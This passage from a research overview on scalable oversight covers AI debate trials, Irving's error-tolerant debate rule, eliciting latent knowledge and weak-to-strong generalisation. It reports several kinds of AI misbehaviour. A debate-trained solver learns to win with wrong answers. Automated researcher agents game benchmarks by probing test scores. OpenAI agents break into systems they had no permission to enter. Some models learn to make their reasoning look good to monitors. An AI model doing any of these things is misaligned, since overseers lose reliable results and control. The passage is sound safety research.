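Newer trials have tested debate itself. They usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a trial in which judges with either mainstream or sceptical views assessed claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

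| Subject and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both trials and consultancy did not, which is encouraging. The gain in the science trial looks larger than it is, because the judges in the debate group started below 50%. Guessing at random would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points. After debate they were still wrong about 42% of the time, so their judgements would be a poor training signal. Accuracy was higher when votes were pooled and when judges were more confident. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right three times in four, but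 they were only about 28% of the total. The experimenters also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists check them.

An AI consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline. Recchia and colleagues think researchers should also compare oversight methods with *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it thinks is right. They knew of no public experiment in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed a leading model in this role.

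### Stronger systems and weaker judges

Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters to win against these judges. Such training could make debaters better at finding flaws or better at exploiting the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reported signs of both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

Researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. They then trained the same model to play both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who argues that her solution is wrong. With Bob's help, the judge kept about the same accuracy for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers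 directly. The gain of two points is small, but her accuracy also held up as training continued, which developers need when they have no correct answers to help them decide when to stop.

In preliminary runs, however, Bob's critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevented him from explaining complicated faults properly. They think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Bob's near-constant wins were easy to notice, but a bias that let him win slightly too often, on questions without known answers, would be much harder to find.

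In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how well oversight works as the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini", and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to win about ten games in eleven. In debate, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis. More capable models were better judges on most sets of questions, but the debaters' success hardly changed with their capability.

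They then calculated the chance that people could cross a large gap by using a series of models, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimated chance of crossing a 400-point gap was 51.7% for debate. It was 10.0% for a game in which one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another tries to spot it, which is closer to the hospital reviewer's problem. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

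Debate did far better than the other three games but still failed almost half the time. These figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting real failures, because the Guards were AI models, the games were simple, and the debaters argued against each other as instructed. Advanced systems might instead cooperate to mislead the judge.

### Small questions that nobody has judged

Debate and related methods are most convincing when a question is hard because there is too much to read. The hospital reviewer can rule on a version number without reading 40,000 lines, and the theory explains why this can be enough. These methods can also help a judge who lacks expertise, because a critic can supply the fact she was missing, but she still has to tell a real fact from an invented one. The experiments suggest that people manage this only some of the time.

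All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because the researchers needed the answers to score the judges. The subjects were new to some participants, but not to everyone. The experiments therefore give no direct evidence about questions on which no one has a track record.

Some strange questions reduce to familiar ones. For example, if two debaters disagreed about whether the pension law for people who live to three hundred would leave the fund without money, they could narrow the disagreement to a birth rate or a line of arithmetic that a judge could check.

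Now suppose they argue about whether the law is fair to the young. They might soon agree about who pays and how much, but still disagree about whether someone who has drawn a pension for two centuries has a claim on 25-year-old workers. One debater could compare the pension to a debt, which is still owed however old the creditor gets. The other could compare it to a monopoly that has lasted too long. The judge knows about debts and monopolies, but she has to decide which comparison fits people who live this long, and splitting the question into smaller ones may only produce more comparisons.

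Breaking an argument into subclaims can also hide a problem that the whole would reveal. Alice might use "fair" to mean equal payments in one subclaim and payments in proportion to contributions in another. A judge who saw only one of them could find it reasonable. Buhl and colleagues point out that cross-examination can catch this kind of inconsistency but prover-estimator debate doesn't. They also worry that some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which project is worth pursuing, comes from long experience and can't be set out as a series of steps. Such judgement is especially important in fuzzy research tasks.

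The debaters also influence which small question the judge finally sees. If judges tend to side with the young in disputes about age, a debater who benefits from that can try to steer the debate about the pension law toward age, even if the real fault is in the arithmetic.

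## Can oversight tolerate human errors in unknown places?

In May 2025, in the short document he had promised Dai, Irving proposed a way for debate to tolerate human mistakes. Under the proposal, people may be wrong about some questions, and nobody has to know which ones. A claim wins only if it would hold up no matter which questions those were.

### A limit on how often people are wrong

The proposal starts with a large procedure, *M*, similar to the imaginary process in the safety case. *M* would give a safe answer if anyone could run it in full, and debate is a shortcut to the same answer. *H* stands for the people *M* consults, and its answer to a given question may vary from one occasion to the next.

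Irving points out that systematic bias can make the full procedure unsafe even before debate is introduced. Suppose the reviewer of the hospital's dosing software wrongly believes that newborns clear a drug as fast as adults. If every branch of the argument depends on that belief, checking them all will only repeat her mistake.

Avoiding every such mistake by itself is a lot to ask of *M*, so Irving begins with a less demanding procedure, *N*, which would be safe if people made no mistakes, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, weighted by how often each occurs. The task is to find a protocol that is safe whenever this assumption holds. Developers could change the rules of the debate, or keep them and build a more robust *M* out of *N*.

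The assumption is meant for mistakes in unknown places. If developers already know about a bias, they can probably deal with it more directly, as Kenton and colleagues did when they limited the length of critiques because their judge favoured long ones.

### What Bob may overwrite

Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Irving lets Bob pick a set of questions that together make up at most ε of μ. Whenever the debate consults a person about one of these questions, Bob may replace the person's answer with any he likes.

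Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite the answers to 100 of them. Whether Alice wins depends on how her argument uses the answers.

| Alice's argument | Overwrites needed to defeat it | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A chain that needs every answer | 1 | Bob |
| A majority of 151 answers, all agreeing | 76 | Bob |
| A majority of 301 answers, all agreeing | 151 | Alice |
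| A majority of 301 answers, 181 of them on her side | 31 | Bob |
| A majority of 1,001 answers, 601 of them on her side | 101 | Alice |

Alice needs at least 201 answers if they all favour her. If only about 60% do, she needs about a thousand, which is a tenth of all the questions.

To see why this rule blocks false claims, suppose Alice's claim is false but human mistakes support it. By assumption, those mistakes make up at most ε of μ, so Bob can pick exactly those questions and correct the answers. *N* then receives only correct answers and rejects the claim. However, Bob can also change correct answers, so a true claim loses too if the only arguments for it are fragile.

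This reasoning works only if Bob can find the right set. UK AISI says that, for debaters with unlimited abilities, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to errors in an ε fraction of questions. Real debaters can only use sets they can describe efficiently. Irving thought something meaningful would still hold for them, but he wasn't confident.

The rule doesn't assume that mistakes are independent, because Bob may choose the most damaging set. This matters because human biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges, according to UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*. Alice therefore needs 301 different questions rather than 301 people answering the same one. If a single bias made people wrong about all 301 questions, they would be wrong about at least 3% of μ, which would contradict the 1% assumption.

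Many arguments also have a step that no majority can support. According to the same agenda, most practical computations are likely to include at least one, such as spelling out what a question means before presenting the evidence. Suppose Alice shows that 301 provisions of the pension law treat young and old equally. If her case also depends on a single judgement that equal treatment is what fairness requires, Bob can ignore the provisions and overwrite that judgement.

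### Which questions count?

The example hides a difficulty by making all the questions equally likely. Bob's limit depends on how common the questions are, so he can overwrite many rare ones instead of one common one. If a single question made up 2% of everything people face, he couldn't overwrite it, and Alice could safely base her whole case on it. But if she relied on 301 questions that each came up once in a million, they would make up only 0.03% of μ, and Bob could overwrite them all.

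The result therefore depends on whether developers measure errors against μ or against ν, the questions that trained debaters send to people. Irving worries that ν may be an alien set of questions that falls mostly inside the small share of μ where people go wrong. Learning theory usually treats a system's rare failures as randomly scattered, but UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that can control where they occur.

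Suppose people are wrong about 100 of the 10,000 ordinary questions, and the trained debaters ask people questions 1,000 times, choosing one of those 100 questions 900 times. If Bob can overwrite the answers to 1% of the ordinary questions (μ), he can change all 100 and so correct all 900 wrong answers. If he can overwrite only 1% of the answers to questions the debaters ask (ν), he can correct ten, leaving 890 wrong. Raising that limit to 90% would let him correct all 900, but hardly any argument could survive that many changes.

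Developers can observe ν but may not know μ, since nobody keeps a list of the questions people ordinarily face. Still, years of experience and correction give some reason to think people are mostly right about ordinary questions, but nobody may ever have tested them on the questions in ν.

### A frozen copy of Bob

Without a further rule, Bob could cheat and win every debate with at most one of his 100 overwrites. A debate may include only one question to a person, so Bob could wait to see which question came up and then overwrite the answer.

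Bob therefore has to settle his choices before the debate begins. He can't write them out because there are far too many possible questions, so Irving proposes saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and using it in place of a list.

1. The debaters receive the claim, and the developers save Bob's state as Cliff.
2. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he would reject the human answer to a particular question. The developers restore Cliff to the saved state each time, so he can't remember earlier questions.
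3. The developers draw random questions from μ and check that Cliff rejects at most a fraction ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for a person, Bob may set the answer only if Cliff rejects it.

Cliff gives the same verdict on a question whether it comes from the random check or decides the debate. The check also takes fairly little effort. Out of 2,000 random questions, he would reject about 20 if his true rejection rate were 1% and about 40 if it were 2%, so the developers could usually tell the two rates apart without consulting a person. But they would need to know μ to draw those questions.

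Alice benefits too, because she can work out what Cliff will do. If he rejects 100 of her 301 agreeing answers, she can concede those and defend the other 201.

The drawback is that Cliff has to plan everything in advance. To choose well, he must anticipate the arguments Alice might use and find their weak points, which could be very hard. Irving suggested building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he didn't know how, because different branches may ask people the same questions. For example, suppose Bob sets aside 50 overwrites for each of two branches, and 40 questions appear in both. Overwriting a shared question damages both branches but uses only one overwrite, so Bob's best choice in the first branch depends on a branch he hasn't explored yet.

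Snapshots have since become the basis of a formal method. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one AI system claims to know the result of a long computation. The checker repeatedly restores the system to a saved state and asks about a different detail each time, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. This removes the need for an honest opponent. The guarantee fails if the system can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset, and Cliff would have the same weakness. Copying a large model's state before every question also takes some computing power, which the analysis leaves out.

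The method was tested on pictures of handwritten digits. A small classifier guessed the digit from six pixels at a time, and it was right 59.4% of the time on random selections of pixels. The computation to be checked was a majority vote over as many as 67 million of these guesses. With 67 million guesses, the checker typically had to look up only 80 to confirm the result, and the chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

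That is an impressive saving, but the conditions were favourable. The experimenters used only pictures where the vote had a wide margin, and they chose the pixels at random, whereas a debater would have chosen pixels that misled the classifier. They also acknowledge that, for a simple majority, the checker could have skipped the protocol and sampled about as many guesses himself.

### How large should ε be?

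In a comment on Irving's proposal, Dai asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but Dai pointed out that for many of the questions developers would want to ask, there are no true answers to compare people's answers with.

Irving suggested two approaches. Sometimes developers can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger, more expert teams with more time. If they also know μ, which he admitted is hard, they can learn something about ε. Suppose expert teams re-examine 2,000 random questions and disagree with the ordinary judges on ten. The developers can then be about 95% confident that the two groups disagree on less than 0.9% of μ. But if both groups share a misconception about another 2% of the questions, the ordinary judges are wrong on about 2.5%, and the experiment can't reveal the shared errors.

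His second approach is to set ε as high as possible while the system can still make progress in a chosen field, such as AI safety research. Developers raise ε until progress stops, then lower it slightly. A higher ε gives more protection but requires more robust arguments. In the example with 10,000 questions, raising ε from 1% to 3% means that Alice needs at least 601 agreeing answers instead of 201.

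This would show developers how much protection they can have, which may be less than they need. If people are wrong about 2% of the questions and progress stops at 1.5%, developers will settle for less than 1.5%, and Bob won't be able to correct every mistake. Irving conceded that the option "isn't amazing", though he expected developers to set many other safety parameters the same way.

Dai also offered an analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Dai imagined an oracle that always answers this question correctly and takes the place of the people in a debate about one particular program. If Alice can't prove for herself whether that program stops, she has to rely on the oracle. But the answers that bear on it are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overwrite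 every one of them and Alice loses.

Dai's argument assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the claim, and Irving's procedure does start with the claim. Irving's reply addressed only how to set ε, not the analogy.

The difficulty seems to extend to ordinary subjects. Questions about one hospital's dosing software surely make up much less than 1% of the questions people face. If ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite everything a person might say about the software, including the version number that would have settled the dispute. An ε of one in a billion would stop him, but people make mistakes far more often than that. Developers could use a narrower μ, such as the questions that reviewers of medical software face. That would help with the hospital's software but not with the copied mind. The question about the copied mind has no weight in any distribution of questions people have faced, so Bob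 could overwrite the answer however small ε was.

Measuring errors against ν would avoid this problem, since debaters arguing about the hospital would mostly ask people about the hospital. But developers would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about whatever the debaters choose to ask.

Human answers may support one another more than the analogy suggests. The same arithmetic applies to drug doses and pension funds, so Alice might be able to build a case from many familiar judgements that Bob couldn't overwrite. Dai had asked which types of question have such arguments, and Irving gave no examples.

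### Later work on fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since made it more efficient to reject fragile arguments, by letting Bob win outright if he can show that Alice's argument depends too much on single answers. Suppose she says that 50 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. Bob would otherwise have to check all 50, but under the new rules he only has to point out that one bad paper would overturn the majority. If she says that 66 papers support it, her argument is as stable as the earlier one about drug studies. If most of the 99 papers don't in fact support the assumption, Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad paper by picking one of the 66 at random.

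The debate can then continue about the paper he picks. After three rounds like this, Bob has at least a one-in-64 chance of exposing a false claim, so running about 190 debates would expose it 95% of the time. In a full check, people would have to answer 99³, or 970,299, questions. The method works for the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds for each claim instead of on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

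As in earlier work, the proof assumes that human judgement in the last round is correct. Limiting fragility limits the damage from human mistakes, but the error can still grow from round to round. If each human answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the error can grow fourfold in each of three rounds, the final conclusion could be wrong up to 6.4% of the time.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, don't use Bob. They require a computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same no matter which ε fraction of the answers it uses is changed. In one of their protocols, a single AI system commits to a complete list of those answers, and the checker compares a random sample of them with people's own answers. If ε is 1% and more than 1% of the list is false, a sample of 200 will include no false entries at most 13% of the time, and repeating the check lowers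 that chance.

This ε is a share of the computation's own questions, whereas Irving's ε is a share of μ. If 301 answers all agree, changing 150 of them doesn't change the majority, so by this measure a majority vote tolerates errors in almost half its answers. But suppose all 301 questions are about copied minds, and one misconception makes people answer every one wrongly. The argument is as robust as before, and the random sample confirms that the AI system reported people's answers accurately, but the conclusion is wrong.

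Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer, though neither method would remove a shared misconception. They leave open how to formalise the idea and how to check a task when nobody can describe the computation that would solve it. The second problem also applies to Irving's proposal, because someone has to specify *M*.

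*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people who make mistakes while checking. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone using these guarantees has to supply both rates for each application, so Dai's question about how to measure ε applies here as well.

None of these papers tested Irving's overwriting rule on human judges. UK AISI lists a closely related open problem: whether the estimator in prover-estimator debate could block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

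Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs on the same arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but no information about how they reached them. They conclude that further progress requires relaxing that assumption, so a better protocol may need some of that information.

Researchers could learn more about where errors occur by studying when people make them. Roger Dearnaley, who also commented on Irving's proposal, argued that a single error rate is much too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or flattered, and the mistakes that come from manipulation may all be biased in a predictable direction. A protocol could account for this by letting Bob overwrite more answers from a tired judge than from a rested one. However, researchers would need records of mistakes that someone later recognised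 to set those limits, and no such records exist for the copied mind.

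## Can AI systems extend human judgement to questions people cannot judge?

Debate and Irving's overwriting rule both ultimately depend on a person answering some question. Developers could instead train an AI system only on questions that people judge well, and then ask it questions that people can't judge. A child who learns to add small numbers can later add numbers that nobody has added before, because she has learned a rule. If a model learned honesty or sound reasoning in the same way, people wouldn't need to be able to judge its later answers.

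Bowkis and colleagues call the task developers want a model to do the *true task*, and the easier task they train it on the *training proxy*. For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design a test that reveals whether a new model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers would find this hard to notice, because they would have little need for the proxy if they could reliably recognise a good new test.

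### Two reporters that pass the same test

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates what could go wrong with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system runs the building's machinery. One part of the system, the *predictor*, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might trap a thief and another might let him take the diamond and leave a glass copy, but the footage would look equally good.

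The predictor can't forecast the footage accurately unless its calculations reflect what the thief did. Such information, which a model uses but leaves out of its output, is its *latent knowledge*. To extract it, developers could add a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure what happened, and then rely on it in complicated ones.

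Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* finds the diamond's location in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions, and reports that.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
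|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | Obvious fake | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can supply the right answer in every case except the perfect fake. A test marked by people can't distinguish the two reporters, because it would have to leave that case out. Many other reporters would also fit the training data. If there are 20 yes-or-no questions that people can't answer, about a million (2²⁰) patterns of answers to them are consistent with perfect performance on the rest. Which pattern the model learns depends on what the training process happens to favour.

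Mistakes in human labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases, the human simulator's answers will match those 100 labels and the direct translator's will not, so the human simulator will score higher in training.

Even so, Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the simple strategy would work. The predictor has already worked out what is going on, and translating that into words may be the most natural way to answer. Their counterexample shows only that training could produce the wrong reporter. They want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method they can imagine failing, however unlikely the failure.

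Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later offered prizes for better strategies. It evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so an honest reporter's answers should vary more.

The counterexample to this idea is a reporter that guesses. If a person watching the footage would think there was a 5% chance that the diamond was fake, the reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness and answer "fake" in 5% of such cases. Its answers change with the predictor's state but carry no information about the diamond.

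The SmartVault is also an easier case than many that concern Wei Dai, because everyone understands what it means for a diamond to be on a pedestal. Christiano and colleagues chose the example partly for that reason. A model might represent every detail of the copied mind and of the dead man without representing anything that settles whether they are the same person. A direct translator could then report all those details without helping the probate judge decide.

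### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can't measure how a model generalises to questions that nobody can judge, because they couldn't mark its answers. They can measure it on a smaller scale, using a teacher that often gets the answers wrong and a set of correct answers that they keep to themselves. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed using a weak language model in place of people and a stronger one in place of a superhuman system. The strong model trains on the weak model's labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers then calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

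(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means that the teacher's mistakes did no lasting damage. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that is right 67% of the time scores 0.23, and one that is right 89% of the time scores 0.97.

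Those are the two main results in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours in total, running their own experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

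Several of their methods use the strong model's tendencies to correct for its teacher's mistakes. One estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based on the teacher's confidence and the answer the strong model already tends to give. It then trains the strong model on corrected labels and repeats the process. Another keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model groups similar examples. The researchers described this second method as alien, though they could still understand it.

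The agents also tried to game the task. On maths problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On a coding task where the model had to predict whether a program worked, an agent ran the program instead. Some agents worked out correct answers by changing their answer to a single test question, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nobody on the team had predicted any of these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to gaming.

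The score of 0.97 may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could check their methods against the test questions as often as they liked. Tests on subjects the agents had not worked on are more informative. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The next best method scored 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse.

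Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved results by only half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic thinks the small gain may reflect a simple first attempt, because the team tried only one method and one way of reading the model's preferences. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also found that the agents' ideas tended to rely on features of the particular models and data they worked with.

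The strong model may also have had an advantage that a superhuman system would lack. It had learned from a huge amount of human text, in which people say what they like and dislike about answers, so the weak labels may mostly have helped it use what it already knew. No such text would exist for a question that nobody has answered.

The type of mistake also matters. Suppose a teacher labels 10,000 arguments as sound or unsound and gets 2,000 wrong. If the mistakes are random, no rule predicts them, and a student that looks for a simple rule will probably learn to tell sound arguments from unsound ones. But if the mistakes all come from labeling every fluent argument as sound, the rule "sound or fluent" fits every label, while "sound" fits only 80%. Training then encourages a strong student to learn the teacher's bias, just as the human simulator learns to copy people's mistakes. Weak models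 have biases too, so these experiments test more than random error, but they don't test the biases that a strong model might share with the people whose writing it learned from.

Anthropic's results still give some reason for optimism. The company hopes a method that works across many subjects could help it train AI systems to evaluate vaguer work that nobody can calculate a score for, such as choosing a research project. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to think of them. If that remains true, people could oversee research they couldn't have done themselves. But Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect ideas to become harder to check if training rewards only results. They suggest that developers could also reward agents for making their work easy to understand.

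### AI systems that assess their successors

Many developers hope to use AI agents to work out how to make more capable agents safe. Each agent would help people decide whether its successor was safe. At each stage, the research would lead to an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Bowkis and colleagues argue that these assessments could be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage them.

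Their argument begins with the fact that researchers can't safely test a powerful new agent by giving it the chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and someone has to decide how much that evidence shows about the new agent. That decision is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because experts may disagree about it and may all be biased in the same direction.

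Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why reviewers may find an AI agent's mistakes harder to catch:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so those that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model it is testing what the test is for.
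- An agent's solution may use concepts or patterns that people can't follow.
- Agents that share weights, training data and training methods may make the same mistakes, whereas human researchers differ more from one another.

They add that agents may produce so much research that nobody can trace how its parts depend on one another.

Shared mistakes can make an assessment overconfident even when the papers behind it are individually sound. Suppose an agent writes ten papers about its successor, and each reports a result that is three times as likely if the successor isn't scheming as if it is. A reader who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent will end up with odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to 1 against scheming, which puts the probability of scheming at less than 0.002%.

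Now suppose all ten papers depend on the same theory of how models behave. After reading them, the reader still thinks there is a 10% chance that this theory is false, in which case the papers are worthless as evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 10% × 50%, or 5%, which is nearly 3,000 times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this probability.

Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others may appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to interfere with its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it couldn't would fail at once. Asking an agent to pick the few most important papers would make the connections simpler, but people would have to trust the agent's choice.

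Some optimists expect that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also produce good judgement on uncheckable ones. Models have already become good at writing, even though it has no clear test of success. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers had a good training signal. Success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong.

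Science has usually recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in this case people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, is more hopeful about such predictions. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he points out that researchers can practise on similar questions whose answers arrive sooner, such as by scoring short-term forecasts or checking which safety arguments for less dangerous systems held up.

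Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can mark, or agents could try to reproduce research that people completed after the agents' training data ended. These experiments could show which methods usually improve judgement, but people would still have to extrapolate from questions that somebody can answer to questions that nobody can.

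### Teaching values that carry over

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He distinguishes *goal alignment*, in which an AI system tries to do what people ask, from *value alignment*, in which it holds to general principles and applies them reasonably in unfamiliar situations or when its instructions conflict. He thinks value alignment matters more in the long run because more capable systems will face situations increasingly unlike those in their training.

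According to Pachocki, developers currently have two main ways to teach a model values. One is to reward good behaviour while the model learns to complete tasks, usually by having another AI judge its actions against a written set of principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations come up in training. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against tricking people but broke into systems they had no permission to enter.

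Developers can also draw on what a model learned from its original training text, for instance by adding text that encourages good behaviour or by steering the model towards a decent character it can already imitate. Pachocki worries that later training can undo the effect. If developers push the model hard enough towards difficult goals, it may learn to bend its good principles until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

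He says nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and he doubts anyone will develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. He therefore considers checking how models behave arguably even more important than the training methods. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In principle, this could help with the SmartVault too. If a reporter's chain of thought began by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe, developers would know they had trained a human simulator.

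But OpenAI's tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, which may teach the models to make their reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

Pachocki still has reasons for hope. Developers could train monitors to read a model's internal calculations along with its written reasoning. He also writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, thanks to methods OpenAI had long been working on, but he gives no figures in the essay and is describing his own company's product. His historical argument is easier to assess. Progress in making models safer has often come from the same research that made them more capable. For example,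 chain-of-thought monitoring only became possible once models could reason in writing. Further progress might also bring better tools, though he warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep up.

Developers also have to decide which values should carry over. Pachocki wants AI systems to act with honesty, integrity and love for humanity. One respondent to *An Alien Mind* on LessWrong agrees that these are good virtues, but doubts that they describe what people ultimately want, or that they would generalise well to situations involving superintelligent systems. For example, a system that loved humanity might try to protect people from their own bad decisions, and people might disagree strongly about how far it should go.

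### How people extend their concepts

Carlsmith thinks philosophy helps with this kind of problem. People start with intuitions about familiar cases, propose a principle that explains them, and test it on strange cases. If the principle gives an answer that seems wrong, they revise either the principle or the intuition, and carry on until the two fit together. He wants AI systems to do *human-like philosophy*, meaning the kind that people would endorse after careful reflection.

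He says "human-like" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. For example, people disagree about whether it is right to use pigs in medical experiments. Our existing moral practices may not settle the question, but we may still care about answering it in our own way rather than in another, equally consistent way. If so, a model may have to learn how people reason about ethics much as a newcomer learns a culture. People also reason differently from one another, so developers would have to decide whose way of reasoning to teach.

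Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do human-like philosophy, since they will be better than people at most things. It is harder to make sure that they use this ability when they apply a concept to a new case. A system might know how people would extend their idea of honesty and still extend it differently.

His most worrying example is manipulation. AI systems may soon be much better at predicting and influencing people's reactions than parents are with children or advertisers are with customers. Even a system trying to avoid manipulating people would have to decide what counted as manipulation in situations nobody has faced before. It often couldn't ask people, because there might not be time or the situation might be too complicated to explain.

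The wording of a question could also influence the answer. Suppose a system asks a minister whether its briefing on the pension law would manipulate her. She says no if the system describes the briefing as a clear summary, but yes if it describes the briefing as something that will almost certainly change her mind. The system can predict both answers before it asks, so it has to decide which wording is fair, and that requires some idea of what manipulation is.

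Carlsmith would teach this kind of judgement by collecting good examples of people applying a principle to a real case. He thinks these would be more useful than most academic papers. People may also be able to recognise good philosophy that they couldn't have written, and scalable oversight might extend this ability. Researchers could let models reflect on their principles in a secure setting and study the conclusions they reach. Carlsmith would also use AI systems to help improve all these methods.

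Dai is less confident that training can capture how people do philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he divides philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- A. People propose new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- B. They evaluate the existing ones.
- C. What they have read and thought changes some hidden state of mind, which affects how they do A and B later.

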